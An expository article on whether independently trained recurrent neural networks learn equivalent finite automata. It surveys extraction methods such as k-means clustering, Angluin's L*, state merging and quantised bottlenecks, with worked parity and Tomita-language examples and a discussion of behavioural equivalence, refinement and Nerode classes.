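# Do independently trained recurrent networks learn equivalent finite-state representations?

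## Recurrent networks, training runs and finite automata

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it carries only a label from a fixed, finite set. Since the late 1980s, researchers have trained recurrent networks on tasks that a small automaton can solve, and have often found that the trained network works much like the automaton. But training starts from random numbers, and two networks with different random starts usually differ internally even when both solve the task. The question is whether they still carry out the same finite-state computation.

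### How a recurrent network works

Write $x_t$ for the symbol at position $t$ and $h_t$ for the network's hidden state, the vector of activations it holds after reading that symbol. Two functions define the network:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

The function $f$ updates the hidden state, and $g$ turns it into an output, such as accept or reject. The hidden state $h_t$ holds everything the network retains about the symbols so far. As van Rossem and Saxe (2025) explain in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, if two different strings lead to exactly the same hidden state, any continuation added to both will produce the same outputs, because $f$ and $g$ start from identical numbers.

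Architectures differ mainly in $f$. The simple network, or Elman network, computes $h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + V x_t)$, where $U$ and $V$ are tables of adjustable weights and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. A second-order network applies its weights to products of a hidden activation and an input, so each input symbol in effect has its own weight table for updating the hidden state. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell, with adjustable gates that control what enters it, stays in it and leaves it. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has fewer gates and no separate cell. For an LSTM, $h_t$ in the definition above has to include the memory cell to represent the whole state.

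### Seeds, hyperparameters and local minima

Training sets the network's weights, usually by gradient descent. Each step computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some example strings, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run is one complete training from one random set of initial weights. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it determines those initial weights.

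Hyperparameters are the settings that the experimenter chooses before training. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), for example, they include a hidden state of 100 numbers and 22 passes through 100,000 training strings of 100 symbols each. The scale of the initial weights is also a hyperparameter, but the particular weights drawn at that scale depend on the seed.

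Even with every hyperparameter fixed, the random seed can determine whether training succeeds. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (NIPS 1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues drew initial weights at random between −1 and 1 and ran each network size twice. Both runs with ten hidden neurons learned the task within the limit of 1,000 passes, but only one of the two runs with six did. Two runs per size is a tiny sample, but it shows that a single run is a poor guide to what a network of that size can do.

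Runs that succeed still end with different weights. The seed sets the starting weights, gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the loss, and many different settings of the weights give a low loss. This is partly for the trivial reason that renumbering the hidden units, and moving each unit's weights along with it, leaves the network computing the same thing, as van Rossem and Saxe note. With 100 hidden units there are about $10^{158}$ such orderings. The more interesting reason is that the training strings constrain only the outputs on those strings, so networks that compute different things can fit them equally well.

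People loosely call these stopping points local minima. Strictly, a local minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss, but training generally stops when the loss is small enough or time runs out, and hardly anyone checks whether the stopping point meets this definition.

Networks with different weights usually have different hidden states. To observe these states, a researcher feeds a network a set of strings and records the hidden state after every symbol. The way the recorded states spread through the space of possible activations is called the activation distribution. It can be diffuse or tightly clustered, depending partly on training conditions. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a small amount of noise to the activation function and found that the neurons' activations moved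 towards the extremes of their range. The hidden states then formed clusters that resembled the states of an automaton, and when perturbed, the activations returned to their original clusters.

A network's activation distribution depends on the strings it processes, so a fair comparison of two runs uses the same strings for both. Even then, clusters in different positions may play the same role in the two networks, so their positions alone don't show whether the computations match.

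### Finite automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of five things:

- a finite set $Q$ of states;
- a finite alphabet $\Sigma$ of input symbols;
- a transition function $\delta$, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol;
- a start state $q_0$;
- a set $F$ of accepting states.

The automaton begins in $q_0$, follows $\delta$ symbol by symbol, and accepts the string if it finishes in a state in $F$. A regular language is the set of all strings that some DFA accepts. Roughly, these are the languages that a machine can recognize with a fixed amount of memory, however long the string. The set of strings with equally many 0s and 1s is not regular, because the running difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

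The standard small example is parity: is the number of 1s in the string even or odd? Two states are enough.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | reject |
| Odd | Odd | Even | accept |

Given the string 1101, the automaton starts in Even. The first 1 moves it to Odd, the second 1 moves it back to Even, the 0 leaves it there, and the last 1 moves it to Odd. It accepts the string, which is correct because 1101 has three 1s. It never stores the length of the string or the positions of the 1s.

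A second-order network without a squashing function can also compute parity with a single hidden unit. The unit starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by 1 for each 0 in the input and by −1 for each 1, so its sign gives the parity. Trained networks are rarely this simple, but they can be just as reliable. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network only on short parity strings, and it still answered correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

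Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, define a recurrent network in the same five-part form as a finite automaton, with the possible hidden states in place of $Q$, the trained update function in place of $\delta$, and a set of accepting hidden states in place of $F$. Unlike an automaton's states, hidden states form a continuous space, in which two states can be near each other or far apart. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat two hidden states as equivalent if the network gives the same outputs from both for every further input sequence. If the network exactly mimics a finite automaton, its uncountably many reachable hidden states fall into finitely many equivalence classes, one for each state of the smallest automaton that does the task.

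Whether a finite automaton is the right thing to look for depends somewhat on the architecture. With unlimited precision and computing time, recurrent networks can in theory compute anything a general-purpose computer can. Merrill and Tsilivis argue that this has little to do with networks trained in practice, citing experiments in which simple recurrent networks and GRUs failed to learn to count while LSTMs succeeded. Counting without limit requires infinitely many states, so a DFA is a natural description of a simple recurrent network or a GRU but may only approximate the richer computation of an LSTM.

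Most experiments in this field use the Tomita languages, seven regular languages over two symbols that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definitions. Language 4 contains every string that does not contain 000. Its smallest automaton has four states. Three track the number of consecutive 0s just read (none, one or two), and the fourth rejects everything after 000 has appeared. Language 5 contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Recognizing it amounts to running two parity automata side by side, which also takes four states.

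The set is useful because experimenters know the right automaton for each language in advance and can check a network against it. However, a high score on random strings is weak evidence that a network implements the right automaton. Language 1, for example, contains only strings made entirely of 1s, so just one of the 1,024 strings of length ten belongs to it, and a network that rejected them all would score 99.9%. This imbalance is one reason training sets often include extra strings from the language.

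### Where the comparison came from

The idea that networks and automata correspond is older than the methods for training networks. Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky formalised finite automata in 1956 partly as a model of neural networks. Experiments followed in the late 1980s. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, a 1988 conference paper by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings from a small finite-state grammar. When tested on 70,000 random strings, the network accepted every grammatical one and rejected the rest, and its hidden states fell into groups that matched the nodes of the grammar. In 1991 Giles and colleagues and, separately, Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained second-order networks on strings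 inside and outside a language, then extracted automata from them. Giles, Miller and colleagues published a fuller journal paper, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, in 1992. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) still starts from the method of those early papers, which turns clusters of hidden states into the states of an automaton.

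### Three possible answers

Suppose several runs on the parity task, each from its own seed, all reach perfect accuracy. What could they have in common?

Independently trained recurrent networks may share only their behaviour, and only on the strings tested. All of them might be right on strings up to length 20 while one goes wrong at length 200. In that case no single automaton describes them all, regardless of their measured accuracy.

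Suppose instead that the networks agree on every string of every length. If the language is regular, they then share a minimal automaton, because the smallest DFA for a language is unique up to the names of its states. But they may still differ in their redundant states, meaning states that give the same outputs for every continuation. Three machines for parity show this. The first has two states, Even and Odd. The second counts 1s modulo 4 and accepts at 1 and 3. The third tracks the parity and the last symbol it read. All three always give the same outputs, and merging redundant states reduces the second and third to the first. Yet they group strings differently. The strings 11 and 1111 reach different states in the second machine but the same state in the third. The strings 1 and 10 reach the same state in the second machine but different states in the third.

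Redundancy like this occurs in trained networks. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton with far more than two states from a network that had learned parity, and merging its redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine. Similarly, Giles and colleagues found in 1991 that each automaton they extracted seemed unique before reduction, even among those with the same number of states, but many of them reduced to the same machine across different network sizes and random starts.

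The most demanding possibility is that runs share the full state partition, so that any two strings leading to the same internal state in one run also do so in all the others. Early evidence suggested that this depends on hyperparameters. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) reported that hidden states corresponded to the nodes of the grammar only when the network had barely enough hidden units for the task. Larger networks could pass the same tests and still give different hidden states to strings that had reached the same node by different paths.

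Which answer is right matters in practice because researchers usually explain a trained network by analysing a single run. If runs share only a minimal automaton, the finding that a network tracks parity will hold for other seeds, but the finding that it counts in fours may not. If runs share only their behaviour on the tested strings, even the parity finding may not hold for other seeds.

Studies of other kinds of network give some reason to doubt that independently trained networks learn equivalent representations. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes one language model's development in detail and compares it with three others trained from different seeds. The large-scale structure recurred in all four, but one feature went through a stage of development in two of the models that it skipped in the other two. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) introduces a new recurrent architecture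 and reports three runs from different seeds in which attention (the weighting of different parts of the input) focused on very different parts of the sequence. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of convolutional networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy but disagreed on about 3% of predictions, and their internal representations remained measurably different. None of these experiments extracted an automaton, so they don't show whether the differences were redundancies that merging states would remove.

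Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that different animals may also learn different but equivalent versions of one algorithm. If so, a mismatch between two animals' neural recordings would not by itself show that they solve the task differently.

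## How an automaton is extracted from a trained network

To compare two training runs as automata, a researcher first has to extract an automaton from each network. There are five main methods. Some use the network's hidden states, while others rely only on which strings the network accepts and so cannot detect differences that exist only in the hidden states.

The methods are easier to compare on a hypothetical network with two hidden units that has learned parity. Like the third parity machine described earlier, this network also tracks the last symbol it read, so its hidden states form four tight clusters.

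| Cluster | Some strings that lead there | Hidden state (roughly) | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty, 0, 110 | (0.9, 0.8) | A | D | reject |
| B | 11, 101 | (0.2, −0.8) | A | D | reject |
| C | 10, 100 | (−0.9, 0.8) | C | B | accept |
| D | 1, 01, 111 | (−0.2, −0.8) | C | B | accept |

A and B hold the strings with an even number of 1s, and C and D hold those with an odd number, so one member of each pair is redundant.

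### Clustering the hidden states

Clustering is the oldest of the five methods. It reads both the hidden states and the outputs. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, it goes like this:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the recorded states into K groups with k-means, which places K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
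3. For each group and each symbol, count which group the network goes to next, and keep only the most frequent transition.
4. Label each group accept or reject according to the network's outputs.
5. Minimise the result by merging redundant states.

The user chooses the strings, the clustering method and the number of groups. Early researchers often used a fixed grid instead of k-means, cutting each unit's range into equal intervals. With a single cut at 0.5, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes the code 1, 0, 0. This works for a handful of units, but each added unit doubles the number of possible codes. Others tried self-organising maps, which fit a small grid of nodes to the hidden states so that neighbouring nodes cover neighbouring regions.

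On the invented network with K = 4, k-means finds the four clusters, and counting transitions reproduces the table above. Minimisation then starts by grouping the states by output, which gives {A, B} and {C, D}. It splits a group only if some symbol sends its members to different groups. No group splits here, because 0 keeps every state in its own group and 1 moves every state to the other group. The result is the two-state parity automaton.

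With K = 3, k-means puts B and D in a single group, X, because they lie closest together. On the symbol 0, X then leads to A if the string was really in B and to C if it was really in D. The extracted machine therefore appears nondeterministic, even though the network is deterministic. Wang and colleagues warn of this effect when K is too small.

Keeping the most frequent transition hides the conflict without resolving it. If the researcher uses every string up to some length, D holds one more string than B, because the string 1 has no counterpart in B. That extra string gives X the label "accept" and sends its transition on 0 to C. The finished automaton accepts every string that contains a 1, which is badly wrong. After minimisation it has two states, like the correct automaton, so the error can't be detected from its size.

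Choosing K too large is usually safer than choosing it too small, since minimisation can remove surplus groups. Wang and colleagues found that the groups were poorly separated and varied a lot when K was below 6. Extraction can still fail with a large K. Merrill and Tsilivis used K = 20 as a baseline on the Tomita languages and recovered the right automaton for the first six, but for the seventh the method produced a single state with 57% accuracy.

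An automaton of unexpected size isn't always a mistake, though. Wang and colleagues extracted automata for languages 3, 4 and 7 with one or two more states than the textbook machines. The training strings all had at least three symbols, and the extra states captured that restriction. The automata described what the networks had learned from their data, which differed slightly from what the experimenters intended.

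A more basic objection, from John Kolen's 1994 paper *Fool's Gold*, is that hidden states that start close together can move exponentially far apart. If so, states that are grouped together now may scatter later, and any finite grouping will eventually appear non-deterministic. Whether this happens depends on whether training produces stable clusters. Wang and colleagues tested it by starting networks from random initial hidden states, and found that a large enough K mostly offset the effect, though success still varied from run to run. This reasonably answers the objection for small networks trained on Tomita languages, but doesn't rule out the problem elsewhere.

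A more recent approach repairs the conflicts. Ginn and colleagues extract transducers, which are automata that also write output symbols, from simple recurrent networks trained on real language data. When a group of hidden states has two competing transitions for the same symbol, and both occur often enough, they fit a classifier to separate the conflicting states and split the group along that boundary. A split can create new conflicts in the groups that lead into it, so they recheck those groups. On producing inflected word forms in Tajik, the extracted transducer got 93.8% of test items right, the same as one linguistics students built by hand. A classical algorithm that learns transducers directly from examples got none right. However, Ginn and colleagues added a penalty during training that encourages automaton-like behaviour, so their results provide little evidence about how neatly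 ordinary training clusters the hidden states.

### Questioning the network with L\*

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, published in 1987, does not use the hidden states. It learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the language contains a particular string. In an equivalence query, the algorithm proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

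L\* stores the answers in an observation table. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) defines the table using two sets of strings, prefixes and suffixes. The prefixes are candidates for states, and the suffixes are tests for telling states apart. The table has a row for every prefix and for every prefix extended by one symbol. Each row lists the answers for its string with each suffix appended.

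L\* can propose an automaton once its table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if the row of every extended string also appears among the rows of the prefixes; otherwise some transition would lead to a state that doesn't exist yet. It is consistent if any two prefixes with the same row still have matching rows when both are extended by the same symbol; otherwise one state would need two different transitions for that symbol. Each distinct row among the prefixes then becomes a state.

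On parity, L\* starts with the empty string as its only prefix and only suffix. The network rejects the empty string, rejects 0 and accepts 1. No prefix has the row "accept", so the table isn't closed, and L\* adds 1 as a prefix. It then queries 10 and 11.

| String | Answer | Role in the table |
|---|---|---|
| empty | reject | prefix |
| 1 | accept | prefix |
| 0 | reject | extension of the empty string |
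| 10 | accept | extension of 1 |
| 11 | reject | extension of 1 |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two prefixes have different rows. The two rows become the states Even and Odd, and the last three lines give the remaining transitions. Five membership queries and one equivalence query are enough. The invented network has four clusters, but L\* returns two states because no string gives different outputs after A and after B.

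Parity is too simple to show what consistency is for. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), which develops its own variant of L\*, illustrates the original algorithm with Tomita's language 5 (an even number of each symbol), using a and b instead of digits. After the first five queries, L\* has the prefixes "empty" and a, and proposes a two-state automaton. In that automaton, a and b lead to the same state because the language contains neither, so the automaton wrongly accepts ba.

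Suppose the teacher returns ba as a counterexample. Angluin's L\* then adds b and ba as prefixes. The strings a and b have the same row, but appending a to each gives aa, which is in the language, and ba, which isn't. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L\* adds a column for the suffix a, which separates the two rows. The strings b and ba still have the same row, but appending b to each reveals another inconsistency, so L\* adds a column for the suffix b. The table now has four distinct rows, one for each state of the minimal automaton.

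Mascherbauer and Aichernig proved L\* correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and the proof applies directly to executable code. If the target language is regular and every counterexample the teacher gives is genuine, L\* finishes, and its automaton is never larger than the minimal one. If the teacher also confirms only correct proposals, the result is the minimal automaton, apart from the names of its states.

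When the teacher is a neural network, the researcher can answer a membership query by running the network on the string, and can check any counterexample in the same way. But nobody can run the network on infinitely many strings, so nobody can fully answer an equivalence query this way. An automaton that L\* extracts from a network may therefore have too few states, but it won't have too many if the network's language is regular.

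Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a practical way to approximate the equivalence query. They build a second, rougher automaton by dividing up the space of hidden states, and then explore it side by side with the one L\* has proposed. At the start, the whole space is a single region. Two kinds of conflict can come up:

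- The network and the proposed automaton classify the same string differently. The string is a genuine counterexample, and L\* gets it.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. That automaton is minimal, so some suffix must distinguish the two states. The researchers append this suffix to both strings and run the network on them. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either one, they have a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region is too coarse and they split it.

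The second kind of conflict comes up almost at once on the invented network. The empty string and the string 1 both fall in the single starting region, but they lead to Even and Odd in the proposed automaton. The network accepts only one of them, so the automaton is correct to separate them and the region has to be split. Weiss and colleagues split it with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a curved boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. Each such split adds exactly one region. Ginn and colleagues modelled their splitting step on this one.

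The user makes few choices. Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string so that the process doesn't stop at a one-state automaton. They make the first split aggressive, cutting along the ten hidden dimensions that differ most. They also set a time limit, without which some networks would yield automata with more than 30,000 states.

With these settings, Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton for each Tomita language in under two seconds, from GRUs with two layers and a hidden size of 100. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated regular languages, and for 36 of them the extracted automaton matched the target language exactly. For comparison, they applied the old grid method to the networks in their main experiments, with two intervals per dimension. After 1,000 seconds it hadn't produced complete automata, and the partial ones often had over 60,000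 states.

They also tested whether their elaborate search for counterexamples worked better than trying random strings. The test language was balanced parentheses, which isn't regular, so a finite automaton can only handle nesting up to some depth. In 400 seconds, their method reached depth 8 on both a GRU and an LSTM, while random sampling reached depths 2 and 3. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses, so they rarely reveal that an automaton fails on deep nesting. Their search also found strings that seemingly perfect networks get wrong.

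The rough automaton and the proposed one can agree completely and still differ from the network. This happened in one of the 54 cases, where the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that was a poor match for its LSTM.

### Merging states in a prefix tree

State merging works in the opposite direction from splitting and starts with far too many states. Merrill and Tsilivis first build a prefix tree, an automaton that memorises a sample of strings by giving each prefix of each string its own state. The tree for the single string 101 has four states, one each for the empty prefix, 1, 10 and 101. Each state records the network's decision on its prefix and the network's hidden state after reading it.

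A prefix tree has no loops, so it can't accept any string outside its sample. Merging creates the loops. Two states merge if they have the same label, accept or reject, and if their hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ point in nearly the same direction:

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) > 1 - \kappa.$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The method uses both activations and outputs. The user chooses the sample of strings and the tolerance κ, but not the number of states.

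The tolerance strongly affects the extracted automaton. On Tomita's language 2, which contains the strings made by repeating 10, a tolerance of 0.5 merged too much and gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. At 0.4 the automaton was correct and almost minimal. At a strict 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation then removed.

A tolerance of 0.01 makes sense for a network of 100 units. In a tanh network with very large weights, every activation is close to −1 or 1, so the network can only be in finitely many states. Two such states that differ in one unit have a cosine of 0.98, so requiring a cosine above 0.99 keeps them apart. Real networks only approximate this limit, and one that isn't close to it may need a different tolerance.

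With that tolerance and 300 strings, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the right automaton for languages 1 to 6 in all five samples, and for language 7 in three of the five. The order of merging can affect the result, because a merged state keeps the hidden vector of only one of the two states it combines. Merrill and Tsilivis argue that this hardly matters when the tolerance is strict, since the two vectors are then nearly the same.

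*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends the method to networks that read real numbers rather than symbols from a finite list. Each transition in the extracted automaton covers an interval of input values. Each state stores a box that encloses all the hidden states assigned to it, and the merging rule compares the centres of the boxes. The user must first divide the inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. If two sequences pass through the same classes but the network labels them differently, the division is too coarse and the user must refine it. On versions of the Tomita languages with decimal inputs, the extracted automata matched the networks on all test sequences.

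An automaton can also be extracted without reading the network's activations. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use two such methods on networks that choose actions from partial observations of their surroundings. One uses Alergia, an older algorithm that merges states with similar statistics about what happens next. The other trains a second network, built to be readable as a finite-state machine, to imitate the original. The aim is to calculate exactly how well the extracted controller performs, which isn't feasible for the network itself. The controller's states don't need to resemble the network's for this purpose.

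### Treating each hidden vector as a state

The most literal approach skips clustering. Van Rossem and Saxe treat the hidden vector after each string in an evaluation set as a state, and count two vectors as the same state if they lie within a small distance ε of each other. To find a transition, they apply the network's update function to a state and look up which state the result matches.

The result is a finite automaton only if enough hidden vectors coincide that every transition eventually leads back to an existing state. In the invented network, this happens after a few strings, leaving the four states A to D. If a network instead gives every string its own hidden vector, the construction yields a tree that keeps growing as the strings get longer, with 2,047 states for all binary strings of up to ten symbols.

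The user chooses only ε and the evaluation strings. The justification is exact when ε is zero, since identical vectors must behave identically on all later input. With a positive ε it is only approximate because, as Kolen pointed out, small differences can grow. Closeness is also not transitive, so two vectors can each be within ε of a third but more than ε apart from each other. Neither problem matters much when the states are tightly clustered, but when they are diffuse the construction may depend heavily on ε.

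Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, also group nearby hidden states, but go further by proving properties of the result. Their networks control a device that reads and writes symbols as it moves over an unlimited grid, so even a small finite-state controller can do arithmetic on numbers of any length. In one design, the hidden state is a list of probabilities, and the weights give, for each symbol, the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The automaton can then be extracted without clustering, by keeping the most probable next state for each state and symbol.

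Papazov and colleagues proved that their extracted controllers exactly carry out the intended algorithms for addition, multiplication and the simulation of any Turing machine. The proofs cover inputs of every length, which testing cannot do, but they apply only to the extracted automata. Extending the result to the networks themselves requires further assumptions about the stability of the hidden states, which Papazov and colleagues support with experiments.

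### Forcing the network to use discrete codes

All the methods so far describe the network without changing it. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) change the network so that it has finitely many states. They train a small additional network, the quantised bottleneck, to compress each hidden state into a short code and then reconstruct the hidden state from it. Every number in the code has to be −1, 0 or 1.

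Rounding to these three values poses a problem for gradient descent, since a small change in the input usually doesn't change the rounded output at all. The usual trick, which Koul and colleagues adopt, is to round when computing the output but to pretend that the rounding step did nothing when computing the gradient. They also use an activation function that is flat around zero,

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

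because otherwise the code would rarely settle on 0.

Researchers then insert the bottleneck into the recurrent loop, so that the hidden state passes through the code at every step. If performance drops, they train the combined network further to match the original network's outputs. Finally, they run it on many inputs, treat each distinct code as a state, record the transitions and minimise the resulting automaton. The method uses the network's activations and outputs. The user chooses the length of the code, the training data for the bottleneck and the amount of extra training.

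Koul and colleagues used this method to reduce Atari-playing networks to small finite-state machines, but their results on the Tomita languages are more informative here. Each Tomita network was a GRU with ten hidden units, and they tried codes of length 8 and 16 for each one.

| Tomita language | Code length | States before minimisation | States after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 17 | 4 | 100% |
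| 4 | 16 | 18 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 8 | 192 | 115 | 96% |
| 5 | 16 | 316 | 4 | 100% |
| 7 | 8 | 25 | 5 | 100% |
| 7 | 16 | 107 | 5 | 100% |

For language 7, the same GRU gave 25 states with one code length and 107 with the other, although minimisation reduced both to the same five. Many of the redundant states must therefore come from the bottleneck, not the GRU. For language 5, the shorter code lost information that the network needed, and minimisation couldn't recover it.

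### What each method can reveal

L\* would return the same two states for the invented network, for a network with only two clusters, and for one that counts 1s modulo 4. This helps when testing whether several runs behave alike, because redundant states drop out automatically. But if ten runs yield the same L\* automaton, that is no evidence that they share a state partition. The version by Weiss and colleagues uses hidden states only to find counterexamples, and every state in the final automaton is there because some string made the network's output differ.

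Methods that build states from activations can distinguish these networks. With suitable settings, clustering, state merging and direct construction would all separate A and B in the invented network. Minimisation removes the difference, so a researcher who cares about it has to keep the unminimised automaton.

It is easy to read too much into those extra states. If K is 6, k-means will split the four clusters of the invented network in arbitrary places, and the new states will look just as redundant as A and B do. A sensible precaution is to vary K, κ, ε or the code length and see which distinctions survive. The distinction between A and B would survive any reasonable setting, and it is simple to describe, since they differ in the last symbol read. A distinction that shifts every time K changes is probably an artifact of the extraction method.

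## What it means for two extracted automata to be equivalent

Automata extracted from two training runs can match in their outputs on short strings, in their outputs on all strings, or in how they sort strings into internal states. It is easy to mistake a match in outputs for a match in internal states.

### Four levels of agreement

Networks A, B and C, which implement the three parity machines described earlier, illustrate the difference.

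| Network | What the state records | Number of states | Effect of a 0 | Effect of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | parity | 2 | none | parity flips |
| B | parity and the last symbol | 4 | last symbol becomes 0 | parity flips, last symbol becomes 1 |
| C | number of 1s modulo 4 | 4 | none | count rises by one, and 3 goes back to 0 |

Network B, whose four clusters illustrated the extraction methods, starts in the state "even, last symbol 0".

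From weakest to strongest, the levels of agreement are:

1. Agreement up to length n: the automata give the same output on every string of at most n symbols.
2. Behavioural equivalence: they give the same output on every string of every length.
3. Refinement: they are behaviourally equivalent, and one state partition refines the other.
4. Identical unreduced automata: they are behaviourally equivalent and have the same state partition. After renaming the states, every transition matches. (States that no string reaches don't count.)

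Refinement and identity both require matching outputs because a partition alone does not determine which strings the automaton accepts. A network that accepted the strings with an even number of 1s would have the same partition as A but give the opposite output on every string.

B refines A, because anyone who knows B's current state can work out A's by ignoring the last symbol. C also refines A, because the count modulo 4 determines the parity. But neither B nor C refines the other, since each separates some strings that the other groups together.

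B and C both have four states, but their transitions differ. On a long run of 1s, B alternates between two states while C cycles through all four, so no renaming of states can make their transitions match.

### Searching for a disagreement

Two finite automata can be compared exactly. Moore (2019), in *Automata, languages, and grammars*, describes how to run two automata in parallel on the same string, treating each pair of current states as one state of a larger machine. A search through these pairs either finds a string on which the automata disagree or proves that there is none:

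1. Start with the pair of start states.
2. For each symbol, follow the transition in both automata and add the resulting pair to the list if it is new.
3. If one state in a pair accepts and the other rejects, stop. The string that led there is a disagreement.
4. If no new pairs turn up, the automata are behaviourally equivalent.

If the search tries shorter strings first, the disagreement it finds is as short as possible. For B and C, it goes through these pairs:

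| Shortest string | State of B | State of C | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | even, last 0 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | odd, last 1 | 1 | accept |
| 10 | odd, last 0 | 1 | accept |
| 11 | even, last 1 | 2 | reject |
| 110 | even, last 0 | 2 | reject |
| 111 | odd, last 1 | 3 | accept |
| 1110 | odd, last 0 | 3 | accept |
| 1111 | even, last 1 | 0 | reject |

Every further symbol leads back to one of these eight pairs. B and C therefore agree on all strings, however long.

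The same table shows that neither B nor C refines the other. If B refined C, each state of B would appear with only one state of C, but "even, last 0" appears with both 0 and 2. Similarly, C's state 0 appears with two states of B. Knowing one network's state lets us infer only the parity of the other's.

Two automata with m and n states have at most mn pairs of states, so if they disagree on any string, the shortest such string has at most mn − 1 symbols. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives the best possible limit, m + n − 2. This limit applies to complete automata, in which every state has a transition for every symbol. If an extracted automaton leaves out a state that rejects everything, the researcher has to add it back and count it.

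*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves that if two automata with m and n states are not equivalent, they give different outputs on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. The proof treats the two automata as one collection of m + n states and puts two states in the same group if no string of up to i symbols gives different outputs from them. At i = 0 there are at most two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each increase in i either splits some group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no later one will. There can't be more groups than states, so at most m + n − 2 increases can split a group. Any two states that differ on some string, including the two start states, must therefore differ on one of at most that length.

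A faulty parity machine reaches this limit. Suppose it counts 1s from 0 to 199, stays at 199 from then on, and accepts when the count is odd. It has 200 states and is right on every string with fewer than 200 1s. The shortest string it gets wrong is 200 1s in a row, which matches the limit of 200 + 2 − 2 = 200 for comparing it with the correct two-state machine. This is the only one of the about $10^{60}$ binary strings of that length that reveals the fault.

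The paired search would still find it quickly, because there are at most 400 pairs to check. For two automata with 100 states each, the limit is 198 symbols. About $8 \times 10^{59}$ binary strings are within that limit, but the search checks at most 10,000 pairs.

A single string on which two automata disagree may not explain much about how they differ. *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete* (2023) gives an example in which the shortest such string is seven a's. A more useful description is that one automaton accepts every string of a's with odd length and the other accepts none of them, and a two-state automaton can express this difference. No known method finds the smallest such description quickly in every case.

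The limit of m + n − 2 also applies only when the number of states is known. A researcher can count the states of two extracted automata, but nobody knows in advance how many states two networks' computations involve. Agreement between the networks on all strings up to length 20, or 200, therefore doesn't prove that they are behaviourally equivalent.

### One language, one minimal automaton

The minimal automaton depends only on the language. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives the standard definition, which groups strings by what can follow them. Two strings w and v are equivalent for a language L if

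$$wz \in L \iff vz \in L \quad \text{for every string } z.$$

This is the Nerode relation. For parity it has two classes, since adding the same ending to two strings changes both parities in the same way. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when its Nerode relation has finitely many classes.

The classes can serve as the states of an automaton. Reading a symbol a takes the class of w to the class of wa, whichever string represents the class, because equivalent strings remain equivalent when the same symbol follows both. If two strings lead to the same state in any other automaton for L, they have the same outputs for every continuation, so they belong to the same Nerode class. Every correct automaton therefore refines this one. An automaton with the same number of states can't split a class across several states, so it must be identical apart from the names of its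 states.

This holds even if the other machine has infinitely many states, so it applies to recurrent networks too. A network that classifies every string correctly must give different hidden states to strings in different Nerode classes.

If two networks give the same outputs on all strings and their language is regular, any accurate extraction followed by minimisation produces the same automaton from both. Matching minimised automata therefore show that the networks behave the same way, but provide no further evidence about their representations. Networks B and C would pass this test, as would two copies of B.

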